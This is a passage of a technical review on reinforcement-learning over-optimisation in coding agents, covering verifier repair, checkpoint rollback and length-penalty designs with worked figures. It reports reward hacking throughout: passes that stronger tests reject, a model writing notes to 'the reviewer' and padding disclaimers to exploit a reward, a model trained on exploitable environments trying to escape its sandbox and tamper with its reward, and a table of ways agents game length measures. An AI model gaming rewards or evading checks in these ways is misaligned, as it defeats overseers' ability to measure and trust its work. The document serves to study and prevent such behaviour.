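In the invented example from earlier, a coding agent's average reward rose from 0.41 to 0.46 in a week while its trajectories doubled from 15,000 to 30,000 tokens. The reward is pass or fail, the old checkpoint is from step 200 and the new one is from step 400.

| Measurement | Step 200 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Training attempts that pass | 41% | 46% |
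| Turns per trajectory | 20 | 38 |
| Held-out score, 200 tasks with three attempts each | 38.0% | 38.5% |
| Commands repeated after compaction | 4% | 4% |
| Tasks solved again without a cap, out of 60 | – | 56 |
| Tasks solved again under a stated 20-turn cap, out of 60 | – | 54 |
| Turns after the last newly passed check | 4 | 21 |
| Passing attempts that stronger tests reject | 10% | 19% |

The held-out score rose by half a point. If attempts on these tasks vary as much as on SWE-bench Verified, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so the true change could be between a loss of about three points and a gain of about four. As far as the developer can tell, the score has plateaued, though it may have improved slightly.

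Forgetting doesn't explain the longer trajectories, because the agent rarely repeats work after compaction and does so equally often at both checkpoints. Of the 56 tasks that the new checkpoint solves again without a turn cap, it fails only two with the cap, so most of these tasks don't need 38 turns. In the saved containers, the last useful change comes at turn 16 for the old checkpoint and turn 17 for the new one, so 17 of the 18 additional turns come after the agent has stopped making progress.

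The regrading rules out the explanation left open so far, that the run is merely wasteful and its reward still tracks correctness. Of 1,000 attempts from the old checkpoint, 410 pass the training verifier and 369 of those also pass the stronger tests. Of 1,000 from the new checkpoint, 460 pass the verifier but only 373 of those pass the stronger tests. The new checkpoint therefore gains 50 passes under the verifier but only 4 under the stronger tests, which is well within the noise. The share of passes that the stronger tests reject rises from 10% to 19%, an increase of nearly four times its standard error.

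The run is over-optimised, and most of the extra reward comes from reward hacking. A length penalty would shorten the trajectories but leave the policy's shortcuts in place. The developer should repair the verifiers and regrade the intermediate checkpoints to find out when the problem began. If the stronger tests reject 10% of passes at step 250, 11% at step 300 and 16% at step 350, step 250 is a cautious place to resume.

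The conclusion would have been different if the stronger tests had rejected 10% of passes at both checkpoints. The later checkpoint would then have kept 414 passes and the earlier one 369, which would be a real improvement on the training tasks. With a flat held-out score, the most likely problem would be overfitting, which calls for more varied tasks.

### Repairs before rollback

The developer should fix faults in memory and limits first, because they affect every later trajectory and every measurement. If summaries fail or the context limit is causing the plateau, the developer should fix the summaries or raise the limit, as Shang and colleagues did, and evaluate again before changing the reward.

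Verifiers come next. After finding that most of their generated tasks had weak tests, Ivison and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol each faulty task together with the judge's label and had it write a repaired version. They then checked that the environments still built and dropped the tasks that the model could not repair, which left 13,565 of the original 14,601. Training the same 9-billion-parameter model on each version gave these scores, with standard errors:

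| Model | Terminal-Bench Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.4 ± 1.9 | 20.5 ± 1.7 |
| Trained on the original tasks | 59.8 ± 1.8 | 27.3 ± 1.4 |
| Trained on the repaired tasks | 65.6 ± 2.0 | 29.6 ± 1.8 |

Repairing the tasks added 5.8 points on Terminal-Bench Lite, just over twice the standard error of the difference. The 2.3-point gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is about one standard error, so it could be due to chance. These standard errors also don't include variation between repeated training runs. Ivison and colleagues think the repaired tasks gave the model fewer shortcuts, which fits the results, although they did not measure how often either agent used one. Training on the faulty tasks still improved the model by more than ten points on Terminal-Bench Lite. A large share of weak verifiers is therefore a reason to regrade a run's results, but it doesn't show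 that the run has failed.

A company with many training environments may need to repair existing ones while its training runs still need new ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes freezing all changes to its production training environments for about a month in April 2026. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults including reward hacks, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and put them back only after fixing them. Automated checks were not enough, because human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training for longer.

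### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

Repairing the verifier does not remove a shortcut the policy has already learned. Further training with the repaired verifier might remove it, since the shortcut is no longer rewarded. Resuming from a checkpoint from before the policy learned the shortcut is more reliable, but it means repeating the training done since then.

Anthropic reports that in February 2026 it rolled back three days of reinforcement learning on its model Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also added excessive disclaimers and caveats to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic resumed from a checkpoint saved before the model learned this behaviour and changed the environments so that the model would not learn it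 again. Without the changes to the environments, the rollback might only have postponed the problem.

In this account, Anthropic describes noticing what the model wrote and mentions no rise in tokens, turns or truncation. Disclaimers add words, so responses may have grown, but there is no evidence that anyone noticed the growth. The case supports reading samples of the model's output, but not using length as an early warning.

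Anthropic also gives a reason to remove reward hacking from a run even when scores are holding up. It trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the model then tried to break out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward function. Before this training, the model misbehaved less in the cybersecurity simulations. Anthropic concentrated faulty environments on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm a few would do in a normal mix.

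A rollback is possible only if the developer has saved what training needs to resume. Yang and colleagues save the model's weights every ten steps but not the rest of the training state, and accept that they must restart after a crash instead of resuming. Rolling back to one of these checkpoints restores the policy but resets the optimiser's running averages, so the first updates may behave differently. With PPO, the developer also needs the critic from the same step, because a later critic has learned to predict the rewards of a policy that used the shortcut.

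### Early stopping and the choice of checkpoint

Early stopping means ending a run when the held-out score stops improving and keeping the best checkpoint. It limits over-optimisation even when the developer doesn't know the cause, but it is hard to decide how long to wait. In Yang and colleagues' main run, a rule that allowed five evaluations without a clear gain would have ended training at step 60 and missed the later improvement. Waiting longer uses more computation but does no lasting harm if the developer keeps the earlier checkpoints. A flat score is therefore better treated as a reason to run the other tests than as an automatic signal to stop.

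Reporting the highest of several noisy scores also overstates performance. Ivison and colleagues chose each run's best checkpoint on Terminal-Bench Lite, which is also one of their two headline benchmarks. With five equally good checkpoints and independent noise with a standard deviation of 2.0 points, the chosen score would be about 2.3 points too high on average. The bias is smaller if one checkpoint is clearly better than the others.

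This bias matters most for the comparison with the untrained model, which had no checkpoints to choose from. It matters less for the comparison between original and repaired tasks, because both trained models went through the same selection. Ivison and colleagues had a fair reason for the rule, because some of the other task collections made training collapse late in the run, so using the last checkpoint would have put them at a disadvantage. A developer with only one benchmark can avoid the bias by choosing the checkpoint on half the tasks and reporting its score on the other half.

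Ending the run for good makes sense once the memory, limits and verifiers are sound and the held-out score still doesn't move. Even then, the agent may have stopped improving because it lacks a learning signal that another method could supply. Before their main run, Yang and colleagues tried GRPO on the same tasks with the same reward. Reward fluctuated without a trend, and the agent solved 46 of the 89 benchmark tasks at both step 10 and step 20. They attribute this partly to groups in which every attempt got the same score, and they used PPO instead. In their experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model, by contrast, reward stayed flat even when they improved the critic's predictions, so they looked for the problem in the tasks and verifiers.

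## How to put a cost on length

If the verifier is sound and the extra turns are mostly waste, the developer can penalise length. Methods differ in which attempts they penalise, how large the penalty is and what counts as length. Most published tests used models that answer in a single message, so the token savings may not carry over to agents.

### A penalty on every trajectory

The simplest design subtracts a fixed price per token:

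R′ = R − λL

where R is the task reward, L the length and λ the price. At 0.01 per 1,000 tokens, a success of 20,000 tokens scores 0.80 and a failure of the same length scores −0.20.

The weakness of this design is that it favours shorter attempts even when every attempt fails. If four attempts at a task fail after 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 30,000 tokens, GRPO without the penalty would give each an advantage of zero. With the penalty they score −0.05, −0.10, −0.15 and −0.30, and their advantages become +1.07, +0.53, 0 and −1.60. Training now reinforces the two shortest failures. That saves tokens if the task is hopeless, but if it is solvable, the policy might have learned to solve it by persisting. In a run like that of Tang, Tao and colleagues, where every attempt failed in 51% of the groups, training would reward failing sooner in about half of the groups.

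Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained models with additive penalties of several strengths. At every strength, responses shortened quickly and task reward suffered. They also tried the formula from Kimi k1.5, a 2025 reasoning model, which gives a correct answer a bonus of

0.5 − (L − L_min) / (L_max − L_min)

where L_min and L_max are the shortest and longest lengths in the group. A wrong answer gets the same amount if it is negative and zero otherwise, so a quick failure earns no bonus. But the longest failure still loses 0.5 while a short one loses nothing, so failing sooner still pays. Training collapsed in their test, and they blame the lack of a rule that limits the length term to successes.

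### Why a small penalty can have a large effect

Making the penalty tiny may not avoid these problems in GRPO, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels out the penalty's size whenever all the attempts are equally correct. The table shows four correct answers under two penalty sizes, one a hundred times the other.

| Length of correct answer | Reward at 0.01 per 1,000 tokens | Reward at 0.0001 per 1,000 tokens | Advantage at either price | Advantage without the division, at 0.01 |
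|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.9990 | +1.34 | +0.03 |
| 12,000 | 0.88 | 0.9988 | +0.45 | +0.01 |
| 14,000 | 0.86 | 0.9986 | −0.45 | −0.01 |
| 16,000 | 0.84 | 0.9984 | −1.34 | −0.03 |

Making the length penalty 100 times smaller divides both the differences in reward and their standard deviation by 100, so the advantages stay the same. The 16,000-token answer is correct, but training discourages it more strongly than it would discourage a wrong answer to a task that half the attempts solve, which gets an advantage of −1.

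The size of the penalty does matter in groups with mixed results, where correctness accounts for most of the variation in reward. If two attempts succeed at 10,000 and 16,000 tokens, two others fail, and only successes are penalised, at 0.01 per 1,000 tokens, the successes get advantages of +1.07 and +0.93. The extra 6,000 tokens lower the advantage by 0.14, compared with 2.68 when every attempt succeeded. The same formula therefore puts much more pressure on length as the policy improves and more groups become fully correct.

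A comparison by Li, Lou and colleagues seems to be an example of this trap. They tested a penalty by Arora and Zanette, which applies only to correct answers, at strengths of 0.01 and 0.2. This twentyfold increase barely changed the length of responses to the fairly easy MATH500 problems, which averaged 1,349 tokens at 0.01 and 1,265 at 0.2, compared with 5,788 under plain GRPO. Accuracy on these problems fell from 87.2% under plain GRPO to 76.0% at 0.01 and 60.5% at 0.2, but stayed at about 41% on the much harder AIME 2024 problems. The trap probably explains the similar lengths, because easy problems produce more groups in which every answer is correct, though the difference in accuracy suggests that the strength still had some effect.

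This problem has two simple fixes. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a coding agent from the company Cursor, omits the division because it would greatly magnify small differences in behaviour between equally correct attempts. Kim and colleagues keep the division for their coding agent but, before applying the length penalty, discard every group whose attempts all got the same task reward.

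### Charging only for successes

The penalty that Kim and colleagues use leaves failures alone. A finished, successful trajectory in which the model wrote n tokens earns

1 if n ≤ N, and 1 − a ln(n/N) if n > N

where N is a free allowance and a sets the strength. With a = 0.2, a success at twice the allowance is worth 0.86, at four times 0.72 and at eight times 0.58, so each doubling costs about 0.14. The reward falls to 0.5, the credit for an attempt that solves the task but hits a limit, only at about 12 times the allowance. Up to that point, finishing is worth more than being cut off.

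The penalty has no effect when only one attempt in a group succeeds. If one attempt in eight succeeds and the other seven score zero, dividing by the standard deviation gives the success an advantage of +2.65 whether its reward is 1 or 0.58. The penalty therefore doesn't discourage long solutions on tasks that the policy can barely solve. It also doesn't stop failures from getting longer.

Kim and colleagues added the penalty in the third of their five training rounds because reasoning had become longer from round to round. This made training more expensive, and checkpoints that produced very long trajectories were harder to improve further. They then evaluated the checkpoint from each round on the same 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks:

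| Checkpoint | Solved | Tokens written | Turns | Tokens per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 39.4% | 11,000 | 37.8 | 291 |
| Round 1 | 48.2% | 12,000 | 20.1 | 597 |
| Round 2 | 53.4% | 16,300 | 30.2 | 540 |
| Round 3, penalty added | 58.3% | 13,200 | 33.7 | 392 |
| Round 4 | 58.6% | 14,700 | 43.4 | 339 |
| Round 5 | 61.6% | 19,300 | 62.9 | 307 |

When the penalty was introduced, written tokens fell by 19% while turns rose by 12%. By round 5 the agent was writing more than before the penalty and taking twice as many turns. The penalty formula counts reasoning, replies and tool calls but not tool output or turns, so working in many short turns adds little to the penalty. However, the penalty may not have caused the rise in turns. Turns were already rising before it, each round used new tasks, and the turn cap in training doubled from 75 to 150 for round 5. On the training tasks of round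 3, tool calls fell from 52.2 to 38.6 per trajectory.

### Multiplying the reward

With a pass-or-fail reward, charging only successes and multiplying the reward by a length factor amount to the same thing, since zero times any factor is zero. Multiplication becomes useful with partial credit or a reward model's score, where there is no clean line between success and failure. Li, Lou and colleagues use

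R′ = R / (1 + α L/L̄)

where L̄ is the average length in the group. With their setting of α = 0.33, a full success of average length scores 0.75, and one twice as long scores 0.60. An attempt that earns little task reward has little to gain from being short.

They compared this rescaling with plain GRPO on mathematics, code and chat. The first two rows of the table are for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the last for an 8-billion-parameter chat model:

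| Test | Starting model | Plain GRPO | GRPO with rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.4%, 13,213 tokens | 57.1%, 11,079 tokens | 60.1%, 7,923 tokens |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.7%, 11,496 tokens | 42.4%, 10,956 tokens | 41.6%, 7,504 tokens |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 77.2, 1,171 tokens | 90.6, 2,343 tokens | 92.8, 1,178 tokens |

Rescaling cut token use by 28% on the mathematics problems, 32% on code and 50% on chat, compared with plain GRPO. Accuracy rose on mathematics and dropped slightly on code. On chat, plain GRPO had doubled the length of responses, and rescaling removed that growth without lowering the score.

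Li, Lou and colleagues choose α by requiring that a top-scoring response of average length still gets a non-negative advantage. They run a short trial and take the largest α that meets this condition in at least 99.9% of cases. The condition can fail in groups where every response gets the maximum reward, and they discard these groups. At α = 1, responses became much shorter but the model improved little over its starting point.

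Partial credit creates a new way to game the formula. An agent that passes four of five checks at average length scores 0.8/1.33, or 0.60, the same as one that passes all five at twice the average length. If the last check is the hard one, the policy may learn to skip it. Tracking the share of tasks solved completely would show this. The formula also measures length relative to the group average, so rewards stay the same if every attempt in a group doubles in length. It favours shorter attempts within each group but does not limit overall length.

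Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HMPO*, multiply by a much harsher factor. Their budget b is the median length of the correct answers in the group. A correct answer of length n earns

min(1, cos(πn/2b) + 0.8) if n < b, and 0 otherwise

In the group of four correct answers, the budget b is 13,000 tokens. The 10,000-token answer scores 1, the 12,000-token answer scores 0.92, and the other two score 0, the same as wrong answers. The reward stays at 1 up to 87% of the budget, falls to 0.8 and then drops to zero, which is more abrupt than the cosine suggests.

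Averaged over five benchmarks, a 9-billion-parameter model wrote 46% fewer tokens while its accuracy went from 82.82% to 82.80%. A 35-billion-parameter model wrote 42% fewer and lost 0.7 points, and a 122-billion-parameter model wrote 19% fewer and lost 0.1. But the pressure to shorten never stops, because the median falls as answers get shorter and half of the correct answers are always at or above it. In the 9-billion-parameter run, accuracy on AIME 2025 held until step 16 and dropped sharply after step 20, so Zheng and colleagues stop at about that point. The method therefore works as a short compression stage after the main training, rather than throughout a long run.

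The formula also fails on hard tasks. When only one attempt in a group succeeds, its own length is the median, so it isn't below the budget and scores zero, and the policy learns nothing from the group. For an agent that solves many of its tasks once in eight attempts, this would remove some of the most valuable data.

Zheng and colleagues also tried adding the length term to the accuracy reward instead of multiplying the two, still giving wrong answers no length bonus. Training did not collapse, and the model used 41.7% fewer tokens with an average accuracy of 80.8%. Together with the collapse in the Kimi k1.5 test, this suggests that keeping failures out of the length term matters more than whether the term is added or multiplied.

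### A price that follows a budget

A developer often knows what an attempt may cost but not which λ would achieve it. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, let the training code find the price. The policy should maximise task reward subject to an average length of at most B tokens, and each response earns

R′ = R − λ · max(L/B − 1, 0)

so a response within the budget pays nothing. After each policy update, the code adjusts the price according to the batch's average length L̄:

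λ ← λ + η(L̄/B − 1), kept between 0 and a ceiling

For example, take a budget of 2,000 tokens, a current penalty coefficient of 0.10 and a step size η of 0.1. A correct answer of 3,000 tokens is 50% over budget and scores 0.95, while a correct answer of 1,500 tokens scores 1. After the policy trains on these rewards, the coefficient is updated. If the batch averaged 2,600 tokens, 30% over budget, the coefficient rises by 0.03 to 0.13. If a later batch averages 1,800 tokens, 10% under budget, it falls by 0.01. Once the average has stayed below the budget for long enough, the coefficient reaches zero and training is ordinary GRPO again.

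The ceiling, B/(L_max − B), prevents a long correct answer from scoring below a short wrong one. If each response is capped at 4,000 tokens, the ceiling is 1, and a correct answer at the cap scores no lower than 0. An earlier version without the max gave a bonus to responses below the budget, and the policy collapsed into extremely short answers.

| Model, average of four mathematics benchmarks | Starting model | GRPO with the same cap | With the budget |
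|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 51.1%, 5,176 tokens | 48.4%, 3,484 tokens | 50.3%, 2,462 tokens |
| DeepSeek-1.5B | 46.7%, 9,940 tokens | 44.5%, 4,892 tokens | 44.6%, 2,914 tokens |

The headline savings are 52% and 71%, but the 4,000-token cap accounts for a good part of them. Compared with GRPO under the same cap, the budget saved 29% and 40% without losing accuracy. On AIME 2024, the hardest of the four benchmarks, the budgeted versions scored 4 and 6 points lower than the starting models. Liu, Zhao and colleagues also prove that, in an idealised version of the method, clipping lowers average reward by at most B/L_max. With their settings for DeepScaleR, that bound is about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is too loose to be of much use.

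The method still divides by the standard deviation, so the size of λ doesn't always matter. When every answer in a group is correct, any λ above zero gives the same advantages. For example, if two answers are within the budget and two equally long ones exceed it, the advantages are +1 and −1. The penalty also applies to incorrect answers that exceed the budget, which rewards failing sooner, but only down to B tokens.

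### Less pressure on hard tasks

A fixed budget is too tight for hard tasks and too loose for easy ones. *Nanbeige 4.2-3B* (2026), the technical report on a small general-purpose agent model, handles this with a separate budget for each problem and a penalty that grows with the share of attempts that succeed. The budget b is the median length of correct answers from earlier checkpoints, and it stays fixed throughout training. The reward is

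R′ = R − α p · (L − b)/(L_max − b)

where p is the share of correct answers in the current group, and the fraction cannot go below 0 or above 1. With α = 0.5, a budget of 8,000 tokens and a maximum of 32,000, an answer of 20,000 tokens has used half of the room above its budget. If every attempt at the problem succeeds, a correct answer of that length scores 0.75. If only one in eight succeeds, it scores 0.97. When all of them fail, p is zero and nobody pays, which removes the incentive to fail sooner on hopeless tasks.

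Training also alternates between phases with and without the penalty, so that the policy can explore longer solutions and then trim them. *SIRI* (2025) similarly raises and lowers a hard cap on length in cycles. Its reward is 1 only if the correct answer appears within the first L tokens, which works best when a group contains both a short correct answer and longer ones to compare it with. Phases make the length curve harder to interpret, because a rise may only mean that a penalty-free phase has begun.

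*Nanbeige 4.2-3B* used the penalty when training reasoning, before a separate stage of agent training, and does not report the tokens saved by the penalty separately from those saved by other stages. If the code divides by the standard deviation, the scaling trap also applies in fully correct groups, where the penalty is already strongest.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Length Shift*, leave the reward unchanged and intervene only when every attempt in a group is correct. They had first tracked problems that a model solved on every attempt from the start. Such problems give GRPO no signal, yet responses to them grew longer throughout training. Words such as "wait" and "however" became more common on both easy and hard problems, which suggests that habits learned on hard problems spread to easy ones.

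Their method, Dynamic Outlier Truncation, calculates a cutoff from the lengths in a fully correct group:

T = mean + 3 × standard deviation

The code cuts any answer that exceeds T by at least 32 tokens and grades it again. For example, if 31 answers have 4,000 tokens and one has 12,000, the mean is 4,250, the standard deviation is 1,392 and the cutoff T is 8,425. The long answer loses its ending, scores 0 and gets an advantage of −5.57, while the others get +0.18 each.

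This affected fewer than 0.5% of responses. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the full recipe went from 30.0% to 52.2% on AIME 2024, and its responses shrank from 15,498 to 5,151 tokens. Most of both changes came from other parts of the recipe, which included an 8,000-token cap. Without the outlier rule, the model scored 51.5% with 6,879 tokens, so the rule shortened responses by about 25%. When Wu and colleagues applied the rule to all groups instead of only the fully correct ones, accuracy fell to 47.8%.

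The rule needs large groups. In a group of G attempts, no length can be more than √(G − 1) standard deviations above the mean. With eight attempts, a common number in agent training, the limit is 2.65, so a cutoff of 3 standard deviations never applies. That cutoff needs at least 11 attempts, and Wu and colleagues used 32. Lowering the cutoff is risky, since training collapsed when they set it at 1 or 2. They have not tested the method on agents. Cutting an agent's trajectory may work differently, because the files the agent has already repaired would still pass the tests.

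### What counts as length

An agent's length can be measured in tokens, turns, tool calls or time, and a policy tends to shift its work to whichever is penalised least. The table lists likely ways to game each measure.

| What the penalty counts | How an agent could lower it without working better |
|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens | Put the reasoning into code comments or replies |
| All tokens the model writes | Take many short turns and let tools print more |
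| Total tokens, including tool output | Read fewer files and hide test output |
| Turns | Pack many commands into one turn |
| Tool calls | Put everything into one long script |
| Time | Skip slow builds and tests |

An agent can sometimes save turns by packing commands together without losing anything, for example by reading five files at once. But if it edits a file, runs the tests and submits in one turn, it can't react when the tests fail. It may also write more tokens, as the models did under Huang and colleagues' one-turn cap.

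Kim and colleagues' finished agent rarely issued several tool calls at once. To measure the effect of doing so more often, they gave it further supervised training, partly on trajectories from an earlier checkpoint that made parallel calls more often. The rate of parallel calls rose from 1.7% to 17.7% and average turns fell from 53.5 to 36.6, but the solve rate on SWE-bench Verified also fell, from 61.5% to 59.6%.

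Cursor's answer, in the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, is to count nearly everything. Its measure x is a weighted sum of reasoning tokens, tool-call tokens, tool-output tokens, final-message tokens, tool calls and turns. The penalty is

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

where k and q control how quickly the curve flattens. Cursor does not publish its values. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, the formula becomes 2(√(1 + x) − 1). The first three units of effort then cost 2, while three more units after 96 cost only 0.30. Cursor chose this shape because users notice a few extra steps on an easy request much more than they do on a task that takes hundreds of tool calls. It reports that the agent learned to make several tool calls in parallel, but gives no token saving.

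The same shape makes the penalty weak against runaway growth, because another turn adds little to the penalty when the trajectory is already long. The logarithm in Kim and colleagues' formula has the same weakness. Both need a hard limit as well.

The weights also determine how the policy trades turns against tokens. If the penalty for a turn equals the penalty for 500 tokens, ten turns of 200 tokens each count as 7,000 tokens, and one turn containing a 3,000-token script counts as 3,500, so the policy will learn to write the script. If a turn counts as only 50 tokens, the ten turns count as 2,500 and the script as 3,050, so separate turns receive the smaller penalty. The developer should base the weights on the actual money or waiting time each turn and token requires, and then check that the agent still reads the results of its tests.

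A length penalty that counts everything doesn't prevent every odd habit. During training, Cursor's model began to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments, or stopped using any tool but the terminal. Cursor occasionally added rewards to discourage such behaviour. Its report doesn't attribute either habit to the length penalty, but reasoning in comments is what one would expect if comments were penalised less than reasoning tokens.

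A reward can also penalise waste directly. Before its length-controlled stage, *Nanbeige 4.2-3B* used a reward model that favoured correct, properly finished answers and penalised repetition. On the agent benchmark PinchBench-V2, the score rose from 55.9% to 75.5% while average length fell from 20,515 to 11,808 tokens. The later agent stage scored individual turns on whether the tool call was correct and whether it added information. A reward of this kind can penalise a repeated download without penalising a useful test, but it depends on a grader that the policy may learn to exploit.

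### Choosing a design

| Situation | Design to try first | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail reward, successes getting longer | Logarithmic penalty on successes, as in Kim and colleagues | Longer failures and more turns |
| Partial credit or a reward model | Rescaling by relative length, as in Li, Lou and colleagues | Tasks left almost finished |
| A known average token budget | Adjustable price, as in Liu, Zhao and colleagues | Lower scores on the hardest tasks |
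| Tasks of very mixed difficulty | Penalty scaled by pass rate, as in *Nanbeige 4.2-3B* | Budgets that are out of date |
| A few very long answers on easy problems | Outlier cutoff, as in Wu and colleagues | Groups of fewer than 11 attempts |
| A finished reasoning model that is too wordy | Short run with a median budget, as in Zheng and colleagues | A sudden fall in accuracy |
| Users waiting for an agent's reply | Combined cost of tokens, calls and turns, as in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* | Skipped checks and very long trajectories |

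## Whether a cost on length prevents over-optimisation

A well-designed length penalty can make trajectories much shorter with little loss of accuracy, but it does not necessarily prevent over-optimisation. Stopping an over-optimised agent from padding its work may not keep its proxy reward aligned with its real performance. The agent could learn to cheat in fewer tokens, so its trajectories would stay short while its real performance got worse.

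### A penalty that kept reward from falling

The most favourable evidence comes from *Beyond the Verdict*, in which Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter agent to judge whether programs written for programming contests are correct. The agent can run code in a sandbox. If it rejects a program, it must also supply an input that makes the program fail, which contest programmers call a hack. The paper's "hack success" is the share of incorrect programs that the agent breaks with a valid input, so it measures good work and is unrelated to reward hacking.

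Accepting a correct program earns 1. Rejecting an incorrect one can also earn 1, but a rejection without an input that breaks the program earns no more than about 0.2. The length penalty then subtracts 0.6 from a trajectory's reward if all of these conditions hold:

- The trajectory scored at least 0.9.
- It is longer than the upper quartile of the group's top-scoring trajectories.
- At least a quarter of the group shares the top score.

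A long success therefore still scores about 0.4, more than a failure does. The table shows the effect in groups of 16, the size used in training, assuming every failure scores 0.2. Deng and colleagues subtract the group's mean reward but do not divide by its standard deviation.

| Successes out of 16 | Successes penalised | Advantage of a long success, no penalty | Advantage with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
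| 4 | 1 | +0.60 | +0.04 |
| 8 | 2 | +0.40 | −0.13 |
| 16 | 4 | 0 | −0.45 |

Training still slightly encourages the longest success on a task that only a quarter of attempts solve. If every attempt succeeds, the training signal depends only on length, because the group would provide no signal without the penalty.

Deng and colleagues continued training from one checkpoint with and without the length penalty. Without it, the median response grew from 22,600 to 29,500 tokens in 50 steps, and the share of trajectories that the harness aborted rose from 13.6% to 26.6%. Nearly all of these had run out of time. The median number of turns stayed at nine, so a turn cap would not have stopped the growth. Mean reward eventually declined. With the penalty, responses were shorter, fewer trajectories timed out and mean reward did not decline late in the run. The researchers switched the penalty on by hand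 when reward levelled off, and it was active for 60 of the first 250 steps.

This is good evidence that a penalty can stop length from growing. It is weaker evidence about over-optimisation, because the training reward itself fell, and in an over-optimised run that reward usually stays steady or keeps rising. A run that loses a quarter of its trajectories to a time limit might also recover with a longer limit. The scoring rule may have made the timeouts worse. Trajectories that hit the token limit scored zero, but the code excluded those that timed out from the update, so nothing discouraged them.

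Some of the extra length may have been useful. Between steps 79 and 179 of the run without the penalty, hack success hardly changed, going from 59.8% to 60.9%, while the share of incorrect programs lost to aborted trajectories rose from 4.5% to 17.7%. Among trajectories that were not aborted, hack success therefore rose from 62.6% to 74.0%. The hardest programs probably timed out most often, which would explain part of this rise.

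The accuracy of the agent's decisions to accept or reject programs fell from 74.8% to 57.8% over the same 100 steps. Timeouts on incorrect programs explain only part of this fall, since the agent also wrongly accepted fewer of those programs (11.3%, down from 17.7%). Together, these two changes lowered accuracy on incorrect programs by about 7 points, so the agent must have done much worse on correct ones, either by rejecting them or by running out of time. It had a reason to lean towards rejection, because 85% of the programs in the training data were incorrect.

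The run with the length penalty kept higher accuracy. This is the best evidence in these experiments that penalising length can protect real performance, but the penalty may have helped only by preventing timeouts.

### What happens when the penalty stays on

Deng and colleagues also applied the penalty at every step. The median response shrank from 25,900 tokens to 17,200 and then to 12,900. Hack success peaked at 62.3% when the median was 17,200 tokens, then fell to 59.1%. Mean reward also fell, from 0.777 to 0.755. By then only 1.1% of trajectories were aborted, so little time was left to save, and the median number of turns had dropped from 10 to 7. A three-point fall in one run could be partly noise, but it fits the researchers' explanation that the penalty had begun to remove useful work.

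Training therefore alternated between phases with and without the penalty. The final agent writes 22% to 33% fewer tokens than the model it started from and takes one or two more turns. Its overall hack success is 62.7%, up from 40.6%.

Experiments on mathematics problems suggest why a length penalty can help at first and do harm later. In *Implicit Compression Regularization*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained models with two kinds of length penalty, each at three strengths. They measured the correlation between length and correctness within each group of attempts at the same problem. The correlation was negative at first, meaning shorter answers were more often correct. It moved towards zero as training continued, so length became a poorer guide to correctness, but the penalty still favoured shorter answers. Stronger penalties shortened responses faster but also lowered accuracy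 faster, on both the training problems and held-out competition problems.

Their alternative gives extra weight to the shortest correct answer in each group, without adding a length term to the reward. When a group has no correct answers, the model is therefore not rewarded for making its wrong answers shorter. The table shows average accuracy and length on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
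|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9%, 9,250 tokens | 68.4%, 8,809 tokens |
| GRPO | 70.6%, 5,998 tokens | 69.5%, 5,689 tokens |
| Penalty relative to a fixed length | 67.6%, 4,311 tokens | 66.3%, 4,712 tokens |
| Penalty relative to the group | 64.4%, 3,967 tokens | 60.3%, 2,993 tokens |
| Extra weight on the shortest correct answer | 71.7%, 5,133 tokens | 71.3%, 4,716 tokens |

For the 4-billion-parameter model, the fixed-length penalty and the extra weight led to almost exactly the same average length, but accuracy differed by five points. On AIME 2024, it differed by 12 points, again at nearly the same length. Short answers therefore did not have to be less accurate, and the loss of accuracy seems to have come from rewarding shortness directly.

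A reward that includes a length term is also a proxy, and a policy can over-optimise it. The original reward had few flaws because checking the answer to a mathematics problem is fairly reliable. After the researchers added the length penalty, the policy could also earn reward by writing less, which is often easier than solving more problems. Accuracy on the training problems fell, which suggests that the policy earned reward this way.

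A developer could log the same correlation and switch the penalty off as the correlation approaches zero. But truncation can distort it. If attempts that hit the limit score zero, long attempts fail by definition, and the correlation is negative even when the extra reasoning would have helped. Once the policy learns to finish in time, the correlation will weaken whether or not the penalty has started to do harm. Calculating the correlation only from attempts that finished is safer.

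### Growth that a penalty did not stop

A penalty can also fail to control length. In their report on the 122-billion-parameter terminal agent, Yang and colleagues write that an additive length penalty "produced unbounded growth beyond 50 turns". They mention this in passing while describing their main run, and don't give the formula or explain the result.

The wording implies that the penalty caused the growth, but the penalty may only have failed to stop growth caused by the reward for each passing test. Elsewhere in the report, Yang and colleagues attribute runaway turn counts to that reward. Telling which explanation is true would require a second run with the same reward and no penalty.

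An additive penalty could fail with this kind of reward. Each passing check is worth 0.05. If a turn uses 1,000 tokens and the penalty is 0.001 per 1,000 tokens, another turn is worth taking whenever it has more than a 2% chance of passing one more check. At exactly 2%, the agent would need 50 turns on average to pass the check. The agent should stop once the chance falls below 2%, but the penalty sets no maximum length.

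A penalty five times as large would raise the threshold to 10%. It would also subtract 0.10 from the reward for a 20,000-token trajectory, which is half of what an agent can receive on a typical task with four checks. The agent might then get more reward by abandoning many tasks early. Because the chance of progress per turn varies so much between tasks, a penalty large enough to stop hopeless retries on one task can discourage useful work on another.

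A penalty isn't always necessary either. Yang and colleagues' main run had none, and its turn count levelled off anyway.

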